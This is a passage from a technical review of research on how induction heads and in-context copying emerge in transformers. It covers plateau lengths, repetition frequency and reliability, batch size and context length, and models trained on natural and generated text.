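The number of different lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers if the lengths start at 1 and are equally common, but only in proportion to the number of triggers if the shortest length grows in step with it. Longer sequences take more computation, however. Kawata and colleagues show that the mixture requiring the least computation per training sequence uses lengths from 1 to N, each with a share proportional to its length. With four triggers, lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent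 of the data. This calculation sets the threshold at exactly 1/N and counts only the computation for each sequence, not how many sequences the network needs.

The proof covers a transformer with one attention layer, whose two weight matrices are each trained with a single large step. Every token already includes the identity of the token before it, so the network needs no previous-token head. In experiments with this network, accuracy on sequences with unequal lengths rose as the range of training lengths grew, and a wider range was needed when there were more triggers. Consistent with the explanation, networks trained on a narrow range often gave the token at the position that the shortcut predicts or at the position that is correct for the shortest training sequences.

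Kawata and colleagues then trained all the weights of a three-layer transformer together, using an ordinary method. Greater variety again improved accuracy on unequal lengths and reduced both kinds of error, although the change was less sharp. The shortcut depends on absolute positions. With relative position encoding, a network could more easily learn to look back a constant distance, but that rule would fail on training data with repeats at several distances. Kawata and colleagues leave relative encoding to future work.

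### How far these sequences are from text

These tasks suggest that a network learns to copy when neither memorized statistics nor fixed positions predict the next token well enough early in training. Memorization can still develop later, as it did in the networks that copied first. A rule too weak to replace copying can still delay it, as single-symbol counts did.

Ordinary prose probably meets the condition about positions easily, because words recur at irregular distances. A positional shortcut is more likely in tables, forms and other documents with a fixed layout. The condition about memory is harder to judge, because some word pairs are the same everywhere while others belong to a single passage. Text therefore resembles neither a countable set of chains nor a new chain for every document. Of the four tasks, only the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues has this mixture, and even there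 a token either is or is not a trigger in a given sequence.

Repetition in these sequences also differs greatly from repetition in text. In the sequences of Park and colleagues, each of the ten symbols occurs about 51 times on average, so nearly every token is a repeat. But the reliability of repetition, the share of repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before, is low. For random tables with k equally treated symbols, it averages 2/(k+1), which is 50 percent for three symbols and 18 percent for ten. An induction head is still useful because it can average over dozens of earlier occurrences. In text, a rare name may have occurred only once before, which helps only if its continuation is reliable. In the trigger tasks, repeats are perfectly reliable, but only for the triggers.

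Artificial sequences also lack the skewed word frequencies and clustered repetitions of natural language unless the designer builds them in. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, whereas in text the words before a repeated token often help predict whether the token that followed it earlier will follow it again.

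## How sequence length, vocabulary and repetition set the delay

Even when copying is the only rule that works, a network may plateau for a long time before it starts to copy. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out how the length of the plateau depends on sequence length, vocabulary size and the amount of repetition. They began with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically, then tested whether the same tendencies hold when a transformer has to form an induction head.

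### Why the plateau lasts

In the simple task, a training sequence consists of T random vectors of d numbers each, and only the last vector matters. The correct answer is W\*x_T, where W\* is a fixed matrix that the model has to learn. The other vectors are noise. The model has one attention score a_t for each position and an output matrix W:

$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,x_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_s e^{a_s}}$$

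To succeed, the model has to put all its attention on the last position and make W equal to W\*. It can't compare the contents of two tokens, so it can't form an induction head. But it isolates one difficulty of forming an induction head, which is learning to attend to a single position among many.

At the start of training all the scores are equal, so each position gets a share 1/T of the attention, and W is zero. Two numbers then describe the model's progress. One, w, measures how far W has moved towards W\*. The other, Δa, measures how far the score of the relevant position exceeds the rest. Early in training they change at the rates

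$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda\,(1+\Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} = \lambda\,w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

Attention cannot improve at first, because while W is zero the output is zero wherever the model attends, so shifting attention doesn't change the loss. The output weights have to learn first, from an average in which the relevant vector has a weight of only 1/T. Once w is above zero, attending to the right position lowers the loss, and Δa begins to grow. More attention to that position gives W a clearer training signal, and as W improves, the gradient on attention increases. The loss hardly changes while this feedback builds up, then drops abruptly.

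Both rates are proportional to λ, so the plateau lasts about 1/λ, or T times the square root of d. Doubling the sequence length T doubles the plateau's duration, while doubling the dimension d makes it about 1.4 times as long.

### Repetition within a sequence and across sequences

Zucchet and colleagues then put B identical copies of the relevant vector into each sequence. With uniform attention, the copies together get B/T of the weight instead of 1/T, and the plateau shortens accordingly:

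$$\text{plateau} \;\propto\; \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{B}$$

With 512 vectors of 64 numbers, the right-hand side is 4,096 for one copy and 1,024 for four copies. The derivation also contains a logarithmic factor, but simulations of the toy model closely fit a power law without it, with exponents of 0.99 for T/B and 0.49 for d.

Copies help here because attending to any one of them is enough. More relevant positions do not always help. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a 2026 paper, each output depends on the sum, modulo 2, of different inputs, and the model has to find all of them. Transformers could learn very sparse and very dense patterns on short inputs, but patterns of medium sparsity became harder to learn as the input grew and were unlearnable at 32 symbols. The B in the formula therefore stands for repeated copies of one item, not relevant material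 in general.

Cross-sample repetition works differently. With probability p, the group replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector that stayed the same throughout training. The model sees this vector far more often than any other, although it appears no more often within a sequence. W learns to handle it early, which gives attention a reason to move to the relevant position. The improved attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. The predicted plateau is

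$$\text{plateau} \;\propto\; \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}$$

For d = 64 and p = 0.5, the denominator is about 4, so the plateau is a quarter of its original length. For p = 0.1, it is about 1.2, which shortens the plateau by 17 percent. At p = 0.01 the effect is negligible, because p is squared in the formula. One item therefore has to be very common before its repetition shortens the plateau much.

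The formula also implies a limit on how much cross-sample repetition can shorten the plateau. If p is 1, d drops out and the plateau is proportional to T alone. The model then has only one vector to learn, but it still has to find it among T positions. Cross-sample repetition doesn't make that search easier, as in-context repetition does. In simulations, the formula fitted the length of the plateau well even though the researchers measured the loss on sequences without the repeated vector.

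### The same task in an ordinary transformer

Zucchet and colleagues next trained a transformer with two layers of four heads on a harder version of the task. The position of the relevant vector changed at random from sequence to sequence, and an extra number attached to each vector marked whether it was the relevant one. The transformer therefore had to use the content of the tokens to decide where to attend. The group trained it with Adam, a widely used method that adapts the size of each weight's updates. The loss again dropped abruptly after a plateau, whose length in training steps followed

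$$\text{plateau} \approx 0.76\; d^{1.29}\; T^{0.80}\; B^{-0.80}$$

Each effect has the same direction as in the toy model, but the sizes differ. Doubling the dimension makes the plateau about 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.4 times in the toy model. Doubling the sequence length makes it 1.7 times as long, compared with 2 times in the toy model.

To find the reason, the group changed one part of the set-up at a time. The number of layers and heads had little influence on the exponents for T and d, but the training method had much more. In a transformer with one layer and one head, plain stochastic gradient descent (which applies the same step size to every weight) gave an exponent of 1.07 for T, close to the theory, while Adam gave 0.57. Adam was also faster overall, by up to almost a hundred times on the hardest versions.

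The plateau also grew more slowly with sequence length when the relevant vector stayed in the same position throughout training. The exponent for T fell from 0.58 to 0.29, so doubling the sequence length added about 22 percent to the plateau instead of 50. A fixed position is easier to learn than a marker in the content. In the trigger sequences of Kawata and colleagues, a predictable position led networks to learn a shortcut instead of an induction head, so a shorter plateau does not always mean that the network is learning to match tokens sooner.

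Cross-sample repetition also shortened the transformer's plateau, more so at higher dimensions, as the theory predicts. But no power law fit the results accurately, partly because the speed at which the loss fell after the plateau varied widely with p, which made the plateau hard to measure. The theory reliably predicts which changes in the data speed up learning, but its numbers do not carry over from one network to another.

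### When the task needs an induction head

The group's last task, associative recall, does call for an induction head. Each sequence is a list of pairs followed by a query, such as M T K R P S and then K, where the right answer is R. A new random pairing for every sequence means that memorizing can't help. Keys and values come from the same vocabulary. Zucchet and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer and counted the steps it took to reach 5 percent accuracy:

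$$\text{steps} \approx 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Doubling the vocabulary size (N_tokens) makes the delay 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs in the context (N_pairs) makes it 4.8 times as long.

The vocabulary result agrees with the clamped runs of Singh and colleagues, in which more characters slowed matching and more labels slowed copying. A larger vocabulary increases the number of both keys and values, so it should slow both matching and copying here. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the effect is fairly weak because the transformer's skip connections, which pass a token's vector forward unchanged, already do most of the copying to the output. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) studies a related task, in which a network must pick out one informative token among noisy ones and recall its label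 from the weights. It also finds that vocabulary size and sequence length compound each other's effect.

A network that picks a value from the context at random reaches the 5 percent accuracy threshold if there are 20 pairs or fewer, so in short contexts the measured time may come before the network can match the query at all. That would make the time appear to increase more steeply with the number of pairs than it does for the induction head itself.

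Attention patterns in a run with 32 pairs and 256 tokens support the link between the jump in accuracy and an induction head. At the same time as the jump, values in the third layer began to attend to the keys just before them, and the query in the fourth layer began to attend to the correct value. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), by contrast, describes a task for which transformers learned the several attention patterns they needed in stages, starting with the statistically most important. They probably did so because each pattern in that task lowers the loss by itself, whereas the two halves of an induction head are of little use separately.

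#### Speeding up recall with repetition

To add in-context repetition, Zucchet and colleagues made the query's pair appear B times on average in the context. To add cross-sample repetition, they used two particular tokens as the query more often than the rest. Their partners still changed with every sequence, so the network could not memorize the answer. They tested the network on sequences without either kind of repetition.

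In-context repetition shortened the delay by up to a factor of four, and cross-sample repetition by up to a factor of two. The group had expected in-context repetition to help more, because the delay depends much more on the number of pairs than on the vocabulary size. Memorization is impossible in this task, so the speed-up also supports Reddy's proposal that repetition in the context helps the copying circuit directly.

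The size of the benefit is less certain because of how the group built the sequences. According to the paper's appendix, each position independently receives the query's pair with probability B/N_pairs. If the sequences without added repetition (B = 1) were built the same way, about 36 percent of those with 32 pairs would not contain the answer, compared with 1.4 percent at B = 4. Some of the speed-up would then come from having more sequences that the network can solve, rather than from repeating the answer.

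### The cost of repetition

Repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but networks trained with too much of it did badly on sequences without repetition. When the query's pair appears twice or more and every other pair only once, the network can find the answer by choosing the most frequent value. This rule doesn't require matching tokens, and it fails when every pair appears once. The rival class in the 2022 image experiments prevented this shortcut. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for language models fine-tuned with examples in the prompt, where contrast among the examples makes the difference between in-context learning and indiscriminate copying of their labels.

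In some heavily repetitive runs, test accuracy began to rise very late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the few training sequences in which the query's pair happened to appear only once. Those sequences still pushed the network slightly toward learning the general rule after the frequency rule had removed most of the error.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers learn simple repetitive sequences without any plateau, so a fast fall in loss on repetitive data is weak evidence of an induction head. It also finds that transformers tend to repeat themselves early in training even when the training data contain almost no repetition. Repeated output at that stage therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to copy from its context.

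Cross-sample repetition has a different drawback, which appears even in the toy model. At p = 0.5, half of the sequences show the same relevant vector, and all other vectors share the remaining half. The other vectors benefit at first because attention grows earlier. After the plateau, however, the model has to learn the rest of W\* from half as many examples, so the loss eventually falls more slowly than it would without repetition. The toy model does not overfit, because the same W\* is correct for common and rare vectors. More realistic networks can overfit, and other researchers have found harm from repeated documents in language-model pretraining.

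Zucchet and colleagues conclude that low diversity in the training data helps a network learn where to attend, while high diversity is better in the long run. They suggest that it might help to make the data more diverse as training proceeds, but they did not test this.

### Why the delay can grow with the square of the context length

In the toy model, the plateau grows in proportion to sequence length, but in associative recall it grew faster than the square of the number of pairs. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, without deriving it, that this is because an induction head needs two attention patterns, each initially diluted by the length of the context. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea with a proof for a simplified transformer.

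Their task shows N items, each followed by its label, and then asks for the label of one of the items. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence. The transformer has two attention layers of one head each and a linear output layer. Muşat and colleagues prove that, if all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. Only three of the 19 became large in their experiments, and together they form an induction head:

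- α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.
- β sets how strongly the query attends to a label that carries a matching item.
- γ sets how strongly the output reproduces the label that the query has found.

Reddy had built a simplified network around three similar quantities, without deriving them from the training of a full network. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the loss fell in almost the same way as before, and slightly sooner. With unit vectors at right angles to one another and the matching pair last, the query's attention to the correct label is

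$$\frac{s}{s+2N-1}, \qquad s = \exp\!\left(\beta\,\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\right)$$

At the start, the query attends equally to all 2N tokens before it. Their average contains the correct label with a weight of 1/(2N), which is enough for γ to start growing at a rate proportional to 1/N. Next, β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N², the product of two factors of order 1/N, and so needs a time proportional to N². The first factor is the effect of β on s, which is small because each label has so far picked up only a faint trace of its own item. The second is the effect of s on the loss, which is small because the correct label is still one token among 2N. The previous-token attention, α, emerges last, also after a time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples the delay when N is large.

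This explanation fits Nguyen and Reddy's network, which had no previous-token step to learn. The amount of training it needed grew only in proportion to N.

The table gives the factor by which each result predicts the delay will change when one property of the data doubles:

| Setting | Context length or number of pairs | Dimension or vocabulary | Copies in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of Zucchet and colleagues (theory) | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
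| Two-layer transformer with Adam, one relevant vector | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Four-layer transformer with Adam, associative recall | 4.8 | 1.7 | no formula |
| Simplified induction head of Muşat and colleagues (theory) | 4 | not part of the task | not part of the task |

The factors of 4.8 and 4 are close, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Muşat and colleagues assume gradient descent in infinitely small steps on the exact average loss, with all weights starting at zero and the query always referring to the last pair. (The network can't exploit the fixed position of this pair, because its position vectors are random in every sequence.) Their simulations confirmed the quadratic growth under these conditions. Zucchet and colleagues' transformers started from random weights and trained with Adam, which had roughly halved the exponent for sequence length in the one-layer network.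 If Adam also weakens the effect of length in associative recall, the exponent of 2.25 is higher than two diluted attention patterns would explain, and something else, such as the low accuracy threshold, may have raised it. The evidence for either exponent is weaker than the evidence for the shared conclusion that the delay grows much faster than the context when both halves of the head have to form.

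Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might help by bringing related items closer together, which shortens the effective context. In their model, however, the query's attention starts out uniform, so a nearby match has no advantage over a distant one. Burstiness would help there only if it put more copies of the relevant item into the same context, as increasing B does in Zucchet and colleagues' formula. In networks whose attention favours nearby tokens from the start, distance could matter too.

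Both groups lengthened the context by adding pairs unrelated to the query, and computed the loss only on the final answer. Longer ordinary text also contains more repeated words, and a language model learns from every position. This may be why Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer.

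## Language models trained on text with controlled repetition

Unlike the networks in the timing experiments, language models benefit from copying for only some of the tokens they predict. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Aoyama and colleagues studied how induction heads form under these conditions, using three kinds of training data: stretches of web text selected by how much they repeat, new text generated from the statistics of that web text, and sequences generated from artificial tables of probabilities. Each kind gives more control over repetition than the one before it but is less like real language.

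### Frequency and reliability of repetition

Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens in a context that appeared earlier in it. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by a token that also followed an earlier occurrence.

In the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the second A, B, E and F are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E is again followed by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence. Two of the four repeats are therefore followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

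In general, for a sequence of n tokens,

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

where c(w) is the number of times token w occurs and c(b) is the number of times the pair of neighbouring tokens b occurs. The product of the two numbers is the share of positions that complete a repeated pair, which is 0.2 in the example. If a token has had several continuations, a match with any of them counts. Reliability therefore tends to rise with context length, simply because a longer context contains more earlier continuations to match.

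Burstiness in the image experiments raised both frequency and reliability. If a context shows the image-label pairs A B, C D, A B and E F, its frequency is 2/8 and its reliability is 1/2. (The paper gives the frequency as 1/8, which is probably a mistake, since it doesn't match the paper's own formula.) Image A has the same label both times, but the reliability is 1/2 because label B is followed by a different image each time. A context with an average reliability below 1 can therefore still contain tokens after which copying always works.

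The group measured both numbers in four large collections of English text. These are the averages when GPT-2's tokenizer splits the text into tokens:

| Collection | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 1,024 tokens | Reliability, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
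| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The choice of tokenizer also affects reliability. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and the pieces recur more often than whole words. In 64-token stretches of CC-100, reliability is 0.09 with T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and 0.06 with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000. Splitting also creates reliable pairs, because the pieces of a rare name follow each other every time the name appears. Aoyama and colleagues point out that results might differ if each token were a whole word.

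They trained their natural-text models only on CC-100, the least repetitive of the four collections, so these figures don't show whether more repetitive text produces stronger induction heads.

### Selecting natural text by repetition

Most runs used a GPT-2-style transformer with 50 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. Each model trained from scratch in a single pass over one billion tokens. One series of runs varied the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

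With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no head's prefix-matching score rose above what chance could produce. More than 95 percent of these contexts contain no repeated pair, so copying would almost never have helped. At 32 tokens, induction heads were very weak at best. With longer contexts, the score began rising after fewer updates and rose more steeply.

A longer context gives the model more tokens per update, more repeated pairs, and more earlier tokens to search from each position. To vary only repetition, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context at 64 tokens, cut CC-100 into chunks of that length, and built training sets in which 30 to 100 percent of the chunks contained at least one repeated pair. They selected whole chunks because deleting or inserting pairs would break the syntax. The method would not work with 1,024-token contexts, because natural text of that length almost always repeats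 some pair.

No induction head formed when only 30 percent of the chunks contained a repeated pair. In the other seven runs, more repetition led to a steeper rise (rank correlation ρ = 0.93, p = 0.002) and a higher final score. The emergence point did not change significantly (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12).

The first result is good evidence that repetition in real text strengthens induction heads, because the batch size and context length stayed the same. However, the selection may also have changed the kind of text, since chunks with repeated pairs are probably more likely to come from lists, instructions or pages about a single named thing. The method also treats a chunk with one repeated pair the same as a chunk with ten.

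### A rule for the emergence point

In a second series on natural text, the group kept the context at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch size, the number of sequences that the model processes before each update of its weights. Larger batches brought the emergence point forward without consistently changing the steepness of the rise. The group then fitted a formula to 35 models:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

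U is the number of updates before the score begins its rapid rise, B is the batch size, and C is the context length. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, B^0.37 is about 2.8 and C^0.62 is about 74, so the rule predicts about 2,800 updates.

The group repeated six combinations with three random seeds each, which allows a closer comparison:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates, average of three seeds | Updates, predicted by the rule | Tokens seen, average of three seeds |
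|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

By the rule, doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to appear by 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by 55 percent. Doubling the context length cuts updates by 35 percent and raises tokens by 30 percent. Whether a change makes induction heads appear earlier therefore depends on whether training is measured in updates or tokens. The number of tokens varies by a factor of 20 across the six combinations in the table, even though all of them use the same small network and the same collection of text, so claims that induction heads appear after a certain number of tokens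 mean little without the batch size and context length.

#### How well the rule holds

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlate at r = 0.986, but this overstates how well the rule predicts. The number of tokens equals the number of updates times B times C, so the prediction and the observation share the factor B times C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test used four fifths of the models to predict the number of updates for the remaining fifth. The predictions explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation, depending on which models were left out.

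The exponents are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. When the group fitted the rule only to the six combinations in the table, the exponent for batch size averaged 0.47 instead of 0.37, and the one for context length 0.59. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), an earlier version of the study, obtained 0.51 and 0.56 from models trained for ten passes over 100 million tokens, and rounded both to one half. Measures of copying other than the prefix-matching score gave exponents between 0.38 and 0.59 for batch size and between 0.47 and 0.80 for context length.

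The table also shows that a single power law is too simple, because both effects weaken as the numbers grow. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cuts the number of updates by a factor of 3.3, but increasing it again to 512 cuts the number by a factor of only 1.2. Aoyama and colleagues connect this with the idea of a critical batch size. Averaging over more examples makes each update more accurate, but beyond that size the gain is small.

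Forming induction heads earlier also does not by itself make a model better. In runs with a context of 1,024 tokens, the final loss on new text fell as the batch size grew to 64, then rose with larger batches, even though the emergence point kept getting earlier. Models trained with large batches also had weaker induction heads at the end of training. Since every model trained on a billion tokens, a model with batches of 512 received only about 1,900 updates, compared with about 244,000 for a model with batches of 4. The large-batch models probably had too few updates left after the emergence point to strengthen the heads fully.

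#### Model size

The 35 models included GPT-2-style transformers with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Model size had no significant effect on the emergence point (p = 0.97). The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in size ranged from emergence about a quarter earlier to about a third later. Olsson and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that the jump in in-context learning came at about the same time in small and large models.

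The Pythia models were trained with batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens. For these values, the rule puts the emergence point at about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Yin and Steinhardt saw Pythia's induction heads around step 1,000, which is compatible with the rule because the emergence point marks only the beginning of the rise. However, this doesn't independently confirm the rule, because the group included the Pythia models when fitting it.

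The largest model the group trained had 350 million parameters. All the larger models came from the Pythia series, which used one batch size and one context length. Nobody has checked how batch size and context length affect the emergence point in models with billions of parameters. The group also used the same peak learning rate in all its own runs, so the rule doesn't cover how the learning rate affects the timing.

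### Text with a chosen frequency and reliability

Selecting chunks controls only whether a chunk repeats a pair. To set frequency and reliability separately, Aoyama and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in CC-100, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. They turned the counts into a table of probabilities for the next token given the current one, and generated sequences of 64 tokens from it:

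1. The first 32 tokens follow the table, except that no token may occur twice.
2. In the second half, if the current token has occurred before, the program brings back one of its earlier continuations with a probability equal to the chosen reliability.
3. Otherwise, the program picks some token that has already occurred with a probability equal to the chosen frequency, and a new token the rest of the time.

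The resulting text has natural word pairs but makes no sense beyond them. The table is the same for every sequence, so a model can memorize it. Copying is useful only because the program adds repetition.

The group trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Induction heads formed when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more. No heads formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when the frequency was 0.9, whereas a frequency of 0.1 was enough for heads to form at every reliability from 0.3 upwards.

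At a reliability of 0.1, adding repeated tokens mostly creates more cases where a copying head promotes the wrong token. At 0.9, copying is nearly always right, and a few cases are enough to train the head.

#### The fitted boundary

To summarize the grid, the group fitted a formula for the best prefix-matching score in each model:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln F + 1.251\ln R + 2.322)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

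Here F is frequency and R is reliability. The weight on reliability is 2.65 times the weight on frequency. If reliability fell by half, frequency would have to rise more than sixfold to keep the predicted score the same. The formula's typical error is about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Setting the score to one half gives the boundary that the group reports:

$$R = 0.156\,F^{-0.378}$$

The boundary is a convenient line through a gradual change. Weaker induction heads form below it. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, for example, the formula predicts a score of only 0.24, yet the group counts this as a combination at which heads form. The same formula can give the line for a weaker head, with a score of 0.2:

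| Frequency | Reliability for a score of 0.5 | Reliability for a score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Logit attribution, which measures how much a head raises the prediction of the right token, gave about the same boundary. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, logit attribution scores were only moderate, although prefix-matching scores were very high. The models' accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences changed more gradually. Near the boundary, some models had heads with high scores but gave few correct answers.

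#### Does reliability really matter more?

The way the program generates text probably exaggerates the difference. When it repeats an earlier continuation, it adds another repeated token, which may then be followed by its own earlier continuation. High reliability therefore raises the actual frequency above the chosen one. If the program works as the paper's appendix describes, a chosen frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 make nearly 50% of the tokens in the second half repeats, instead of 10%. Swapping the two values would therefore change the number of repeated pairs with this program, although Aoyama and colleagues argue that it leaves the number unchanged.

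Reliability still seems to matter more after allowing for this. By the same calculation, a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 produces about twice as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3, yet induction heads formed only in the second case. This is fairly good evidence for the direction of the result, but not for the factor of 2.65.

#### Why natural text falls below the boundary

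The boundary does not predict whether a natural text will produce induction heads. Induction heads formed in models trained on CC-100 with 64-token contexts, although the formula predicts a score close to zero. In 64-token chunks of CC-100, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The generated sequences have no repeats in their first half, so a frequency of 0.17 over a whole chunk corresponds to a frequency setting of about 0.35. At that setting, the boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.23, about three times the value for CC-100.

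A likely reason is that the program applies one repetition rate to all tokens. In real text, a repeated "the" is seldom followed by the same word as before, while the first piece of a repeated surname is almost always followed by the second. A low average can therefore include a minority of very reliable repeats, which may be enough to train a head. Reliability also varies between 64-token chunks of CC-100, with a standard deviation of 0.09, which is larger than the average. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a reasonable approximation of language. The generated text also has a smaller vocabulary and no structure beyond pairs, either of which could change how much repetition it takes to form a head.

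The grid therefore shows how frequency and reliability trade off when everything else is uniform. To apply it to real corpora, researchers would need to know how reliability varies from token to token, which the two averages do not show.

### Word order, categories and skew

The table that the group took from CC-100 has other properties that might help induction heads form. To separate them, Aoyama and colleagues built artificial tables with 10,000 tokens and varied three properties:

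- **Local dependency**: the probabilities of the next token depend on the current token. Without local dependency, every row of the table is the same.
- **Categories**: tokens belong to groups, and tokens in the same group have similar continuations, as nouns or verbs do. The average similarity between rows is 0.4 within a group and 0.1 between groups. In tables without categories it is 0.1 throughout.
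- **Overall token frequencies**: these are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian.

A table without local dependency can't have categories, because all its rows are equally similar. That leaves nine tables. The group used an optimization procedure to find tables with the required properties, then generated text from each at three settings of repetition and trained a model on each of the 27 datasets. Judged by the prefix-matching score, induction heads formed in these cases:

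| Table | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian, with categories | no | yes | yes |
| Zipfian, without categories | no | no | yes |
| Uniform or bell-shaped, with or without categories | no | no | yes |
| Any shape, without local dependency | no | no | no |

No table produced induction heads when repetition was low, and every table with local dependency did when it was high. Skewed frequencies and word categories made a difference only at the intermediate setting, near the boundary, where induction heads formed only if the table had both. This agrees with the earlier grid, where the table from CC-100 also produced induction heads at this setting, since natural language has both properties.

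The evidence that skew and categories matter thus comes from one combination of frequency and reliability. It also shows that neither is necessary when repetition is plentiful. Chan and colleagues' image experiments likewise produced strong in-context learning without any skew, as long as most sequences were bursty.

#### Copying without local dependency

Induction heads need local dependency, judging by the prefix-matching score. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that if the current token doesn't help predict the next one, the model may not learn to use earlier tokens for its predictions. But the comparison changes predictability as well as local dependency. The uncertainty about the next token is between 6.2 and 6.5 bits in the tables with local dependency, which is close to the natural value, and between 9.5 and 13.3 bits in the tables without it.

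At the highest level of repetition, models trained without local dependency had heads with low prefix-matching scores. These models could still copy, since they scored well on logit attribution and were good at continuing repeated random sequences.

The group points out that although the table treats tokens as independent, the program adds repetition, so tokens in the finished text depend on earlier ones. This explains the copying but not the low prefix-matching scores. The heads might use another mechanism that attends to a different position, but the group did not investigate them. They don't qualify as induction heads under a definition that requires a head both to attend to the right token and to make the model more likely to predict it. The safest conclusion is that local dependency affects how a model copies, but not necessarily whether it copies.

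### Why longer contexts hasten induction heads here

Zucchet and colleagues, who studied associative recall, and Muşat and colleagues both found that longer contexts delayed the induction head. The rule for natural text appears to contradict these results. In language models, increasing the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens at a batch size of 16 made the induction head emerge earlier, with the emergence point falling from about 20,300 updates to 3,200.

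Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to three effects of a longer context:

- The model sees more tokens per update, which makes each update more accurate.
- Natural text contains more repeated pairs, and more reliable ones.
- The right token is harder to find, because it is further away on average and has more competitors.

They suggest that the first two effects dominate in natural text, while associative recall, where the added pairs are unrelated to the query, mainly measures the third.

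The evidence for these effects is uneven. The batch-size runs support the first effect, because a larger batch adds tokens per update without changing repetition or the difficulty of the search. But the rule implies that this effect is not the whole explanation. It predicts about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and 5,600 for batches of 256 sequences of 64 tokens, although both contain the same number of tokens. The gap is smaller with the exponents from the six repeated combinations, and the group did not run the comparison directly.

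More repetition could explain the rest, but the runs with selected chunks showed no clear effect of repetition on the emergence point. They do support an effect on the steepness of the rise. A longer context could also help in ways that the three effects don't cover, such as by making it more likely that a token has already occurred in the context.

The group has only indirect evidence from language models for the third effect. In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens, the emergence point moved later again at the longest contexts. The benefits of more tokens and more repetition may have levelled off there while the search kept getting harder. In the repeated runs with a batch size of 16, the benefit of longer contexts also shrank. Going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates by a factor of 3.0, and going from 256 to 1,024 cut it by a factor of 2.1. Doubling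 the context to 2,048 cut it by a factor of only 1.1, where the rule predicts 1.5.

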